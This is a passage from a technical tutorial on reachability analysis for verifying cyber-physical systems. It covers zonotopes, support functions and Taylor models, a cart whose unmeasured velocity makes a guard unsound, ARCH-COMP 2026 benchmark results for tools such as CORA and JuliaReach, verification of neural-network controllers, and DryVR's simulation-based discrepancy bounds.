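Suppose the dynamics rotate the plane by 45 degrees in each step, and the starting set is a square with sides of length 1, centred on the origin. After one step, the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it has sides of length √2. If the tool keeps only this box and rotates it in the next step, the new box has sides of length 2. After eight steps the real square is back where it started, but the box has sides of length (√2)⁸ = 16 and covers 256 times the area.

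This is called the wrapping effect. Shorter steps do not prevent it, because they require more boxes. Sixteen turns of 22.5 degrees also complete a circle, but the final box has sides of length 72. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, point out that once a tool simplifies the set at each step, taking more steps generally no longer reduces the error.

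For linear dynamics, a different order of calculation avoids the problem. The tool keeps the effects of the starting set and the disturbance apart:

- Zₖ = exp(Aδ)·Zₖ₋₁, starting from Z₀ = Ω₀
- Vₖ = exp(Aδ)·Vₖ₋₁, starting from V₀ = V
- Yₖ = Yₖ₋₁ ⊕ Vₖ₋₁, starting from Y₀ = {0}
- Ωₖ = Zₖ ⊕ Yₖ

Only Y grows more complicated, and the tool never multiplies Y by the matrix. It can therefore put a box around each piece before adding it to Y without enlarging the box around Y, because the box around a sum of sets is the sum of their boxes. In the example of the square, the tool always turns the original square and draws a box only to report the result, so the sides of the box never exceed √2. Without simplification, the time and memory needed for the original recurrence grow with the square of the number of steps. Althoff and colleagues report that they grow only linearly for the regrouped version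 with zonotopes or support functions.

### Which shapes to use

The algorithm needs three operations, which are multiplication by a matrix, Minkowski sum and convex hull. Systems that switch modes also need intersections, to find the states in which a switch can happen. No common shape does all four well. Besides zonotopes, the main choices are:

- A box gives a lower and an upper limit for each variable.
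- A polytope is a bounded region with flat faces. A tool can store it as a list of linear inequalities or as a list of corners.
- An ellipsoid is a stretched ball, which a centre and a matrix describe.
- A support function gives the furthest extent of a convex set in each direction ℓ, that is, ρ(ℓ) = max { ℓ·x : x in the set }.
- A star set has a centre and generators like a zonotope, but its coefficients αᵢ may satisfy any chosen predicate instead of just lying between −1 and 1.

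The comparison below draws on the survey by Althoff and colleagues. "Enclose" means that the result is generally a different kind of shape from the original, so the tool has to put a larger shape of the original kind around it.

| Shape | Matrix multiplication | Minkowski sum | Convex hull | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | enclose | cheap | enclose | cheap |
| Ellipsoid | cheap | enclose | enclose | enclose |
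| Polytope (inequalities) | cheap if the matrix is invertible | exponential | very costly | cheap |
| Polytope (corners) | exponential | exponential | cheap | very costly |
| Zonotope | cheap | cheap | enclose | enclose |
| Support function | cheap | cheap | cheap | no general formula |
| Star set | cheap | cheap | no general formula | no general formula |

The computation grows exponentially because the number of corners does. A cube in ten dimensions has 20 faces but 1,024 corners, yet it can be stored as a zonotope with one centre and ten generators. Zonotopes lose some accuracy when the tool encloses the hull for the first step. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) lists this as one of three sources of looseness in its algorithm, along with the margin for curvature and the allowance for inputs that vary within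 a step. It also proves that the computed set converges to the exact one as the step shrinks.

A support function gives how far a set extends in a given direction, so the tool doesn't need to build the set itself. To find how far a set extends in direction ℓ after multiplication by a matrix M, the tool computes how far the original set extends in direction Mᵀℓ, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. For a Minkowski sum it adds the two sets' extents, and for a convex hull it takes the larger. The extent of a zonotope with center c and generators g₁, …, gₚ is ℓ·c + |ℓ·g₁| + … + |ℓ·gₚ|.

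For example, the cart's final zonotope extends to −6.92 in the direction (2, 1), so 2e + v is at most −6.92 after one second. The box alone gives a looser upper bound of −6.41.

Each direction ℓ gives a linear inequality, ℓ·x ≤ ρ(ℓ), and joining several of these with "and" gives a reachset predicate that an SMT solver can use directly. Four directions are enough to check a geofence with four straight sides. Describing the whole set accurately can take many more, especially in high dimensions. According to Doyen and colleagues, keeping the error within ε in n dimensions can take a number of directions proportional to 1/εⁿ⁻¹.

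### Choosing the step

A hundred steps are quick to compute for a cart with two variables, but models with hundreds of variables can need tens of thousands of steps, each requiring a lot of computation. Most methods either fix the step size or adjust it to keep the error below a chosen limit. Either way, the user has to guess in advance how accurate the sets must be to prove safety.

Bjørn and colleagues use the safety property to choose the step size. Their algorithm tries a large step and checks whether the resulting set is safe. If not, it goes back and halves the step, and after several successes it tries doubling the step again. It prepares the sets for all step sizes in advance. Since exp(2Aδ) is the square of exp(Aδ), it computes only one matrix exponential from scratch. It also builds the first set for each larger step from the set for the step half as long, which avoids the huge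 margins that the formula gives for long steps.

On a model with 578 variables, the algorithm took 971 steps and 2.57 seconds, while the faster of the two fixed-step methods in the comparison took 50,000 steps and 123 seconds. On a 48-variable model of a building, the algorithm took 239 steps instead of 10,000.

Bjørn and colleagues acknowledge that the results cannot be reused if the safety property changes. This matters for environment models because an engineer may want to use the same guard-reachset pair with several geofences, but the sets are only as tight as the original geofence required. A fixed, small step may be better for a pair that will be used in many proofs.

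Another way to avoid small steps is to use a polynomial zonotope, whose edges can curve because it multiplies its coefficients together as well as adding generators. In one example from *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024), a single polynomial zonotope covers a five-second time horizon.

### A velocity that the program cannot read

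The cart's program reads pos and sends tgt. The cart has no speed sensor, so v is a hidden variable, which makes it easy to make mistakes when writing guards.

If the cart starts from rest, it never overshoots. The rate of change of 2e + v is 2v + (−2e − 3v) = −(2e + v), so 2e + v decays towards zero without changing sign. A cart at rest short of its target has e < 0 and v = 0, so 2e + v starts and stays negative. To pass the target, the cart would have to reach e = 0 with v > 0, which would make 2e + v positive.

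An engineer who tests the cart only from a standstill will therefore find that it always stays between its starting point and its target. It seems natural to write this as a pair that mentions only position. If the target equals the current position, that pair implies that the cart stays where it is, which is wrong for a cart that takes time to slow down. Hsieh's hand-written model for the vehicle between home and work contains the same rule, "if tgt = pos, then pos′ = pos". The rule is correct there because the speed of his more realistic vehicle is always proportional to the remaining distance.

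Suppose the cart leaves the 90-metre mark from rest with its target at 100. After one second it is at 94 metres and moving at 4.65 m/s. The program then detects a pallet at 95 metres and sends tgt = 94, meaning "stop here". Now e is 0 but v is still 4.65, so the distance past the new target is

4.65·(s − s²), where s = exp(−t).

The overshoot is largest when s = 1/2, after 0.69 seconds, when it is 4.65/4 ≈ 1.16 metres. The cart reaches 95.16 metres and hits the pallet, whereas in the model it stays at 94 metres.

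The guard "pos = tgt" is unsound because it accepts any velocity, while the engineer computed the reachable set only for v = 0. The model therefore forbids a move that the real cart makes, so a safety proof can succeed even though the cart crashes. Adding finer pairs does not fix the error, because joining pairs with "and" only removes moves from the model. More tests from a standstill would not reveal it either, because it appears only when the program changes the target while the cart is moving.

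### Bounding the velocity

One fix is to bound v in the guard and compute the reachable set for every velocity within that bound. The guard can include v even though the program cannot read it. But the guards must cover the invariant, so the invariant must include the same bound, and the environment step must preserve that bound.

If the program never sends a target more than 10.5 metres from the position it reads, −7 ≤ v ≤ 7 works as a velocity limit. At 7 m/s, the brake term slows the cart by 21 m/s², which is as much as the spring term can speed it up when the target is 10.5 metres away. The exact solution confirms that the limit holds throughout the round, since the speed is at most 7·(2s − s²) for the first 0.69 seconds and at most 5.6 m/s after that.

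The invariant's speed limit is higher than the 5.25 m/s that a cart reaches from near rest, because the program may send a new target 10.5 metres ahead while the cart is already moving. An invariant with a limit of 5.25 m/s would therefore fail the environment step.

A sound pair for "stop here" then has the guard "pos = tgt and −7 ≤ v ≤ 7". Its reachset predicate allows the cart to be up to 7/4 = 1.75 metres from the target and keeps v between −7 and 7. The safety proof now fails unless the program stops the cart at least 1.75 metres before the pallet, even when the real cart is barely moving. A more detailed invariant that links the possible speeds to the program's recent commands could allow the cart to get closer.

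### Changing the target only near rest

The other repair keeps the tight guard −0.2 ≤ v ≤ 0.2 and changes the program so that each trip begins with the cart nearly at rest. The program cannot read the speed, so it waits at least five rounds before changing the target. If a trip starts with v in this range and the cart no more than 10.5 metres from its target, the cart's speed after five rounds with the same target is at most 0.15 m/s.

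With this rule, resetting the target to the current position moves the cart by at most 0.05 metres. The proof becomes longer because the cart moves fast in the middle of a trip. The invariant has to state which positions and speeds are possible after each number of rounds, and the guards have to cover all of them. The program also cannot react to a pallet until the five rounds are over, so the rule suits a cart on a clear track better than one that has to make emergency stops.

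A program could shorten the wait by calculating the speed from its last two readings. If the target has not changed, the current speed is

−0.214·(previous e) − 0.418·(current e).

If each reading is off by up to 0.2 metres, the program's estimate is off by at most 0.13 m/s. However, the estimate's two coefficients come from the same matrix used to compute the reachable sets, so if the real brakes are weaker than in the equation, both the estimate and the environment model are wrong.

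### A spacecraft benchmark

The ARCH workshop holds a yearly "friendly competition" in which developers run their verification tools on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest results for linear dynamics. Two tools took part, CORA (written in MATLAB) and JuliaReach (written in Julia), and both ran on the same machine.

One of the eight problems involves a spacecraft approaching a target in orbit. Its state has four variables, two for position and two for velocity. The spacecraft starts 900 metres from the target along one axis and 400 metres along the other, give or take 25 metres each, with a velocity of exactly zero. When it comes within 100 metres, its controller switches from approach to a rendezvous attempt. During the attempt, it must stay inside a cone in front of the target and keep its speed below 0.055 m/s. If it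 aborts, it must drift without touching the target, which the benchmark models as a box 0.2 metres wide. The tools have to check these requirements for 300 minutes of flight.

The speed limit describes a circle, which no finite list of linear inequalities can match exactly. The tools instead check whether the velocity lies in an octagon inside the circle, so any velocity that passes is below the limit. The organisers relaxed the original limit of 0.05 m/s because a counterexample showed that the spacecraft could exceed it.

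The versions differ in when the abort can happen. A dash means that the report lists no time.

| Abort | CORA (s) | JuliaReach (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 51.87 | 1.09 |
| At 120 minutes | 10.94 | 1.17 |
| Any time from 120 to 145 minutes | 27.40 | 1.79 |
| At 240 minutes | 39.05 | 108 |
| Any time from 50 to 150 minutes | 120 | – |
| Any time from 0 to 240 minutes | 239 | – |

JuliaReach used boxes for this problem and CORA used zonotopes. JuliaReach was much faster on the easier versions, but it has times for fewer of them, perhaps because boxes are loose approximations. For the abort at 240 minutes, JuliaReach's developers had to use a smaller step and merge fewer sets at a time or group them differently, and JuliaReach took almost three times as long as CORA. Althoff and colleagues do not rank the tools.

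Mode changes cause much of the difficulty. To continue after a switch, a tool has to intersect its sets with the region where the switch can happen, and neither zonotopes nor support functions handle intersections well. If the abort can come at any time in a long interval, the tool also has to follow many possible switches at once. Hsieh's rounds avoid part of this work because the command stays constant during each round, so a mode change in the program never interrupts a reachability computation. Only switches inside the low-level controller, such as the spacecraft's switch at 100 metres, interrupt one.

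Developers often tune their tools to a particular problem in the competition, which most users lack the time or knowledge to do. To test the tools without tuning, the competition includes randomly generated linear systems that the developers do not see in advance. CORA solved all six sizes, from 10 to 5,000 variables, in less than a minute each. JuliaReach has times only for systems of up to 100 variables, and it took 779 seconds on the largest.

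## A turning vehicle, and how sets are computed for nonlinear dynamics

One matrix moves all of the cart's starting states at once, but this stops working when a robot turns. Consider a vehicle that drives at a constant 10 m/s while its program commands a heading. Let θ be the angle in radians between the actual heading and the commanded one, x the distance along the commanded direction, and y the distance to the side. A low-level controller closes the gap between the headings:

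dx/dt = 10 cos θ, dy/dt = 10 sin θ, dθ/dt = −θ.

Each round lasts one second. Suppose the vehicle starts at x = y = 0 with a heading error of up to 0.5 rad (about 29 degrees) to either side. After one round, a vehicle that starts aligned is 10 metres ahead, while one that starts 0.5 rad off is 9.47 metres ahead and 3.10 metres to the side. The possible final positions form an arc, and any convex shape that contains the arc also contains positions the vehicle never reaches.

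### Conservative linearisation

Conservative linearisation replaces the nonlinear equations with linear ones and treats the difference as a disturbance. Near θ = 0, cos θ is close to 1 and sin θ is close to θ, so the tool writes

dx/dt = 10 + w₁ and dy/dt = 10θ + w₂.

The remainders w₁ and w₂ are the errors in these approximations. For headings within a limit h of zero, w₁ lies between −10·h²/2 and 0, and w₂ is at most 10·h³/6 in size:

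| Headings within | Largest w₁ (m/s) | Largest w₂ (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 rad | 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 | 10 × 0.00017 = 0.0017 |
| 0.5 rad | 10 × 0.125 = 1.25 | 10 × 0.021 = 0.21 |

A range of headings five times as wide makes w₁ 25 times as large and w₂ 125 times as large.

A general-purpose tool bounds the Lagrange remainder. For one variable, the bound is half the squared distance from the linearisation point times the largest second derivative in the set. For the sine within 0.1 rad this gives 0.0005, instead of the 0.00017 that follows from special facts about the sine. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes* (2020) explains that a tool can enclose the remainder in an interval and convert that into a zonotope. The tool can then add the zonotope at every step, just as it adds the bumps in the cart's track.

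With a single bound on the remainder for the whole round, the computed set includes positions up to 1.25 metres short of the 10-metre mark, but the real shortfall is at most 0.53 metres. The remainder shrinks as the controller reduces θ during the round, so recomputing the bound every 0.1 seconds cuts the computed shortfall to 0.60 metres.

The bound must cover every heading that occurs during a step, but in general those headings depend on the disturbance being bounded. One solution is to guess an error set, compute the reachable set with it, and check that the guess contains every remainder that can occur there. If it doesn't, the tool enlarges the guess and repeats the computation and check. *Efficient Backward Reachability Using the Minkowski Difference of Constrained Zonotopes* (2022) uses this kind of scheme to work backwards from a target set.

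An uncertain speed makes the remainder much larger. If the speed can be anywhere from 9 to 11 m/s, v·sin θ is a product of two unknowns, which no linear equation can represent. For headings within 0.1 rad, the remainder in dy/dt rises from 0.0017 m/s to about 0.1 m/s.

### Wide sets and splitting

The real remainder depends on the heading, but the linearised model lets it take any value in its range. For example, a vehicle that starts perfectly aligned always ends 10 metres ahead, but in the ten-step model it can end anywhere from 9.40 to 10 metres ahead.

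In this example, the excess from each step is only added to the total, because the heading does not depend on the position. If the controller also steered towards the centre of a lane, the excess in y would widen the range of headings, which would increase the remainder in the next step. The computed set could then grow without limit even though every real vehicle settles into its lane. Althoff and colleagues warn in their survey that the error of a linear approximation becomes too large unless the dynamics pull trajectories together strongly enough.

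The nonlinear category of the 2026 ARCH competition includes a test of this effect, a model of enzyme activity with seven variables. The tools compute its reachable set for 20 time units from three starting boxes, which allow each variable to deviate by 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 from its central value. Althoff and colleagues report the final width of the set in one variable and the computing time:

| Starting deviation | CORA | JuliaReach | Ariadne | DynIbex |
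|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.01 | 0.004 (9.3 s) | 0.003 (1.1 s) | 0.004 (24 s) | 0.01 (12 s) |
| ±0.05 | 0.042 (17 s) | 0.019 (0.7 s) | 0.029 (99 s) | 0.40 (29 s) |
| ±0.1 | 0.060 (248 s) | 0.031 (0.9 s) | 0.21 (299 s) | 2.07 (1,820 s) |

CORA used linearisation for the two smaller boxes. Making the starting box five times as wide made the final set about ten times as wide. For the largest box, CORA's developers had to switch to a polynomial approximation, which kept the set narrow but took much longer. DynIbex is a library that encloses the results of standard numerical integration. When its starting box was ten times as wide, its final set was about 200 times as wide, even though its developers had split the box into 64 pieces.

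Splitting helps because the remainder shrinks faster than the set. If we divide the vehicle's headings into five intervals, each extends 0.1 rad on either side of its midpoint. The tool linearises each piece around its own midpoint and moves that point along with the set. The remainder is then at most 0.05 m/s in each direction, compared with up to 1.25 m/s for the undivided set. Each piece can also become a separate guard-reachset pair, with its interval of headings in the guard.

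The vehicle needs splitting only in θ, because x and y do not appear on the right-hand side of its equations. If every variable needs splitting into five intervals, there are 25 pieces in two dimensions, 125 in three and almost 10 million in ten. *Reachability computation for hybrid systems with Ariadne* (Benvenuti, Bresolin and colleagues, 2008) describes a tool that splits a set only when it becomes too large. Ariadne then rounds the pieces outwards to the cells of a fixed grid. This loses accuracy, but it guarantees that the search ends, because a bounded region has finitely many cells.

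### Taylor models

A Taylor model approximates the trajectories instead of the equations. It consists of a polynomial in time and the starting state, plus an interval that contains the error. The polynomial can represent a curved set, so the interval only has to cover the remaining error.

For the first 0.1 seconds of the vehicle's round, a good polynomial for the heading is θ₀(1 − t + t²/2), where θ₀ is the starting heading. The tool guesses an error interval, say ±0.0001, and tests it with the Picard operator. This operator substitutes the candidate into the right-hand side of the differential equation and integrates. For dθ/dt = −θ, the result is

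θ₀(1 − t + t²/2 − t³/6), with an error of at most 0.0001·t.

The extra term θ₀t³/6 is at most 0.000083, and the integrated error is at most 0.00001. Their sum, about 0.000093, is within the guess of 0.0001, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the real heading stays within the Taylor model. A guess of ±0.00005 would fail because the operator would return a larger error, about 0.000088. The tool would then enlarge the guess or shorten the step.

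Integrating the cosine of the heading gives the position:

x = 10t − 5θ₀²(t − t²), with an error of at most 0.003 metres.

Linearisation needs an error bound of 0.125 metres for the same 0.1 seconds. According to Althoff and colleagues, JuliaReach builds its Taylor models by first computing a series without any guarantee, then using interval calculations and the Picard test to find a valid error bound.

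A Taylor model, as a predicate, is a polynomial formula that links the state before a step to the state after it. Unlike a guard-reachset pair, it therefore records which starting state leads to which end state. *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* (2019) uses this kind of link to speed up the search for starting states that lead to a violation.

### Polynomial zonotopes

A polynomial zonotope lets a tool keep the curved terms of the dynamics instead of treating them as a disturbance. For the vehicle, the tool can keep the second-order term of the cosine:

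dx/dt = 10 − 5θ² + w₁ and dy/dt = 10θ + w₂.

For headings within 0.5 rad, w₁ is now at most 0.026 m/s. The sine has no second-order term at θ = 0, so w₂ can still reach 0.21 m/s.

The starting headings are θ = 0.5α, where the coefficient α lies between −1 and 1. Squaring this gives θ² = 0.25α², which a polynomial zonotope can store exactly. After 0.1 seconds the set is

(x, y, θ) = (1, 0, 0) + α·(0, 0.476, 0.452) + α²·(−0.113, 0, 0),

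with an error of at most 0.003 metres in x and 0.021 metres in y. An ordinary zonotope has no α² term, so it would need a separate coefficient for the last vector. This would allow a vehicle to lose 11 centimetres of forward distance while pointing straight ahead.

The step is easy to work by hand because the equation for θ is linear. Polynomial differential equations have no general exact solution, so tools add a further approximation. Althoff and colleagues describe this approximation in their survey and note that Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes can represent the same sets. Polynomial zonotopes are easier to add, because adding two Taylor models requires renaming their variables.

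### From a curved set to an SMT solver

If the tool keeps the third-order term as well, the possible positions at the end of the round are, to within about a centimetre,

x = 10 − 0.54α² and y = 3.16α − 0.07α³, where −1 ≤ α ≤ 1.

An engineer can give this to an SMT solver as a predicate with α as an extra unknown. The solver then has to handle polynomials, which is much harder than handling linear inequalities, and some nonlinear formulas are beyond current solvers. In one competition problem, the trajectory of a predator-prey model nearly touches a circle. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems with continuous motion, could not prove that the trajectory enters and leaves the circle. Althoff and colleagues report that only a question of real arithmetic remained, but the solvers that KeYmaera X uses could not yet answer it.

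Putting a box around the set avoids polynomials. For the whole round, the box is 0 ≤ x′ ≤ 10 and −3.2 ≤ y′ ≤ 3.2. Suppose a post is 9.9 metres ahead and 2.8 metres to the left. The box contains the post, so the safety proof fails. However, a vehicle 2.8 metres to the left can be at most about 9.57 metres ahead by the end of the round, so it never reaches the post.

Two slanted inequalities remove this false alarm:

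x′ + 0.34y′ ≤ 10.53 and x′ − 0.34y′ ≤ 10.53.

Every reachable position satisfies both, but at the post the sum x + 0.34y is 10.85. The predicate is still linear, so the solver can handle it easily. Choosing directions to suit the safety question may therefore recover most of the precision lost by using a box.

Boxing also loses the relationship between heading and position. At the end of a real round, a vehicle far to the left still points slightly left. The box also includes states where that vehicle points right, so computing the next round from the box includes motions that cannot happen.

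### Rounding errors and software bugs

The mathematics guarantees an enclosure only if the computer carries it out correctly. Computers usually store numbers in binary to about 16 digits, so they cannot store 0.1 exactly. Adding 0.1 ten times in standard arithmetic gives 0.9999999999999999. If a tool used this result as the upper limit of a set that should include 1, the computed set would exclude a reachable state. The gap is tiny, but an SMT solver treats the limit as exact, and rounding errors can grow over thousands of steps.

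Interval arithmetic prevents this by storing a lower and an upper limit for every number. It rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the true value lies between them. Ariadne controls rounding in this way throughout its calculations. DynIbex accounts for rounding errors and the error of numerical integration, and JuliaReach uses interval bounds for its Taylor models.

Some tools instead accept a small numerical tolerance. PRoTECT searches for a barrier certificate, a function that separates the reachable states from the unsafe ones because no trajectory can cross from where it is negative to where it is positive. On a benchmark with two coupled oscillators, its solvers were numerically unstable, and Althoff and colleagues describe the certificate as valid within a tolerance of 10⁻⁷. Someone would have to prove that this tolerance cannot hide a violation before using the certificate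 in a formal proof.

Interval arithmetic does not protect against programming mistakes. When the developers of KeYmaera X moved it to a new version of the Scala programming language, they introduced a bug in a feature that the traffic benchmark needed. The proof appeared to succeed, but KeYmaera X's last step is to compare the statement it has proved with the original one. The two did not match, so it reported no result.

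The developers of a formally verified solver use a proof assistant, which checks every step, to prove that the algorithm's output contains all solutions of the equations. *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* lists one such proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, among the tools for nonlinear reachability. Another option is to check each result after an ordinary algorithm has produced it. KeYmaera X can certify Taylor models this way, but for the enzyme model it needed 23 million proof steps to cover 0.1 of the 20 time units.

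None of these checks can detect whether the equations describe the right system. JuliaReach does not support disturbances that change over time, so in the traffic benchmark its developers treated each disturbance as an unknown constant. The resulting set can correctly enclose the states reachable under constant disturbances and still miss states reachable when the disturbances vary.

### The traffic and spacecraft benchmarks

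The traffic benchmark uses the same equations for position as the turning vehicle, but the speed and steering angle also change. A controller follows a planned path, and the complete model has ten variables. The tools must show that the car hits no obstacle and stays on the road, and that the controller never commands more steering or acceleration than the car can deliver.

The starting set is narrow, allowing errors of 0.002 metres in each position coordinate, 0.0004 rad in heading and 0.006 m/s in speed. Disturbances can change the acceleration by up to 0.3 m/s² at any moment. CORA used conservative linearisation with steps of 0.005 seconds and verified the scenario in 152 seconds. Linearisation suits this problem well, at least at the start, because a heading error of 0.0004 rad gives a remainder of 0.00000008 times the speed.

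DynIbex took 573 seconds. JuliaReach took 32 seconds but solved an easier problem, because its disturbances were constant. PRoTECT accepts only polynomial dynamics, so it could not express the cosine. Ariadne does not yet support the benchmark's changing control inputs.

The competition also has a nonlinear version of the spacecraft problem, which keeps the full formula for gravity. The spacecraft again starts within 25 metres of a given point along each axis, but its velocity along each axis can now be anywhere from 0 to 5 metres per minute. It can abort at any time from 120 to 150 minutes into a 200-minute flight. CORA verified this version in 37 seconds, JuliaReach in 61 and DynIbex in 141. Ariadne could not finish because the uncertain abort time produced too many separate trajectories, which it could not merge.

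### Neural networks as low-level controllers

A robot's low-level controller, which may be a neural network, is part of the environment, so a reachability tool has to include it in the dynamics. In most benchmarks the network reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output constant in between. The tool alternates between passing a set of states through the network and computing how the robot moves under the resulting set of commands.

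Passing a set through a neural network raises the same problem as the sine and cosine. A common type of artificial neuron, called a ReLU, outputs max(0, z) for an input z. If z can be anywhere from −1 to 2, the output lies between 2z/3 and 2z/3 + 2/3, so the tool can replace the ReLU with the linear function 2z/3 plus an error in the interval [0, 2/3]. The errors from one layer pass into the next, and the network's output affects its own next input.

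One of the 12 benchmarks with neural controllers in the 2026 competition is a car with the same cosine and sine terms, steered by a 500-neuron network that updates its commands every 0.2 seconds. The starting set is 0.05 wide in each position coordinate and 0.01 wide in heading and speed. The car must reach a target region within 10 seconds. Althoff and colleagues report that JuliaReach took 7 seconds to verify this, CORA took 8 and CROWN-Reach took 11. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the motion.

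A quadrotor drone with 12 state variables was much harder. Its three position and three velocity coordinates can each start anywhere within ±0.4, and it must settle at an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 seconds. CORA verified this in 33 seconds using polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers reduced the starting range to ±0.004, and that run took about 10 seconds. Covering the full set with boxes of that size would take 100⁶, or a trillion, runs.

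How engineers train a network can affect verification as much as the choice of tool. In another benchmark, a robot with the same cosine and sine equations must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. The benchmark's designers trained one network in the standard way and another on sets of uncertain states. CORA took 412 seconds, with repeated splitting, to verify the standard network and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets. JuliaReach could verify only the network trained on sets.

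The tools also differ in how often the network updates its output. A fourth tool, immrax, models the updates as continuous. On one pendulum benchmark, it found a violation, while the other three tools proved that the pendulum behaves correctly when the network updates every 0.05 seconds. An environment model built from these sets therefore has to use the update interval of the real hardware.

The networks in these benchmarks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, far fewer than many networks in practical use. The list of solved problems hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, though JuliaReach's time for the car fell from 16 seconds to 7. No tool fully solved a spacecraft docking problem whose speed limit depends on the distance to the target. Simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's computed set grew uncontrollably, and JuliaReach could prove the property only for half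 the range of starting velocities.

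## A model race car and a drone known only from simulation

The tools for linear and nonlinear dynamics all start from equations, but many robots come without any. Their behaviour depends on controller code, block diagrams and tables of measurements, which an engineer can run together as a simulator but cannot easily write as dx/dt = f(x, u). In one of Hsieh's examples, a model race car and a quadrotor drone make the same trip, and a tool computes their reachable sets from simulated runs alone.

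The geofence is a rectangle with corners at (−4, −4) and (4, 0). Each vehicle starts in a small rectangle around (−3, −3) and heads for a target at (3, −1). The runs, or traces, come from the simulator in CyPhyHouse, a set of tools for programming groups of robots. Ghosh, Jansch-Porto and colleagues built the simulator on Gazebo, a general robot simulator, and took the car and the drone from existing open projects (*CyPhyHouse*, 2019).

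The car's computed set stays inside the geofence, so the guard-reachset pair for this start and target is a safe abstraction. The drone's set is larger and crosses the boundary. Hsieh attributes this to severe overshoot and reports no safe abstraction for the drone. Tuning matters, because Ghosh, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) found that the same drone model passed a similar check with different controller settings.

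The hand-written overshoot rule could not have proved the car safe. Hsieh sets the maximum overshoot at a third of the distance. Applied to the x-coordinate alone, this lets a vehicle that starts at −3 and heads for 3 reach 3 + 6/3 = 5, which is outside the geofence. The computed set stays below 4, so the simulated car overshoots by less than a sixth of the distance when it starts at −3.

This pair covers only one starting rectangle and one target, so a full proof would need more pairs, or copies of this one made by symmetry.

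### How far apart two runs can drift

The tool DryVR, which Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017) present in *DRYVR*, computed both sets. It treats a robot as known rules for switching modes plus a simulator whose inner workings it ignores. Hsieh's division between program and environment follows the same idea.

A simulator shows where the robot goes from one starting state, while a reachable set has to cover infinitely many. DryVR fills the gap with a discrepancy function, which bounds the distance between two runs in terms of their starting states and the time elapsed. The bound must shrink to zero as the two starting states move together. The simplest form is exponential:

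distance at time t ≤ (distance at the start) · K · exp(γt).

The factor K allows for an early spread, and the rate γ describes whether runs converge or diverge afterwards. If every start lies within 0.5 of a simulated one, K is 1.2 and γ is −0.5 per second, then after two seconds every run is within

0.5 × 1.2 × exp(−1) ≈ 0.22

of the simulated run. With γ = +0.5 the radius is 1.63 instead.

These values are illustrative, but the difference between them would determine whether the race car's reachable set stays inside the geofence. The target at (3, −1) is 1 unit from both the top and right edges. If the simulated vehicle is at the target after two seconds, a radius of 0.22 keeps the whole set inside, while a radius of 1.63 extends it past both edges, even if no real run crosses them.

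Lecture slides by Mitra, one of DryVR's developers, set out how such tools build a set and use it:

1. Cover the starting set with balls.
2. Simulate one run from the centre of each ball.
3. Widen each run by the discrepancy bound, so that it contains every run from its ball.
4. Check the widened runs against the unsafe states.
5. If the result is unclear, use smaller balls and repeat.

Each ball is a square if we measure distance by the larger of the two coordinate differences. Replacing one square of half-width 0.5 with four of half-width 0.25 halves the radius from 1.63 to 0.82. The set then clears both edges if the simulated runs overshoot the target by less than 0.18. Using four squares requires four simulations instead of one.

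DryVR reports a robot as unsafe only if it finds a run that enters the unsafe states or a piece of the widened set that lies entirely inside them. In a test by Fan and colleagues, one car overtook another. When the second car started 14 to 16 units along the road and the first within 1 unit of zero, DryVR proved the manoeuvre safe after four refinements and about three and a half minutes. When the second car started at 4 to 6.5, DryVR reported a collision.

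The method also needs a deterministic simulator, one that always produces the same run from the same start. Random gusts could push two drones 0.01 apart however close together they started. The distance would grow tenfold if they started 0.001 apart and a hundredfold if they started 0.0001 apart, so no single value of K bounds the growth in every case. An engineer can still include a steady wind by treating its speed as another variable in the starting state.

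### Learning the bound from simulated runs

With equations, an engineer could derive K and γ. DryVR estimates them from pairs of simulated runs. Taking logarithms turns the exponential bound into a straight line:

ln(distance at time t / distance at the start) ≤ ln K + γt.

Each pair of runs gives one point for every recorded moment, and the task is to find a line that lies on or above all the points. For example, two runs that start 0.4 apart might be 0.28 apart after one second and 0.16 apart after two. The ratios are 0.7 and 0.4, and their logarithms are −0.36 and −0.92. For K = 1.2 and γ = −0.5, the line is at −0.32 and −0.82 at those times, so it lies above both points.

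Many lines would work, but a high one would make the computed set wider than necessary. DryVR therefore uses linear programming to minimize the bound at the end of the period.

A single exponential fits some robots poorly. Suppose the distance between two drones doubles in the first second, then falls to half its original value by the end of the next. An exponential that stays at twice the original distance covers both changes but is four times too wide at the end. One with K = 8 can fit the end exactly, but it makes the set eight times too wide at the start. DryVR can instead divide the time into intervals and learn a rate for each. Fan and colleagues found that rates of 2 or more gave very loose sets, so the tool makes each interval as long as it can while keeping the rate below 2. On their benchmarks, dividing the time gave a more precise result for an engine controller and made little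 difference elsewhere.

### The sample bound and its weak point

The line lies above every sampled point, but new points may lie above the line. Fan and colleagues define the error of a line as the probability that a newly drawn point lies above it. Their guarantee is that if the tool draws

k ≥ (1/ε)·ln(1/δ)

points, then with probability at least 1 − δ the line has an error below ε. For an error of 1% and a confidence of 99.9%, k is 691.

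The error ε is the share of behaviour that the bound may fail to cover. The confidence 1 − δ is below 100% because the sample may be unlucky. For example, all the drones might happen to start in calm parts of the room.

If a line has an error above ε, a random point lies on or below it with probability less than 1 − ε, so all k points lie on or below it with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵏ. This is at most exp(−εk), which is at most δ for the stated k.

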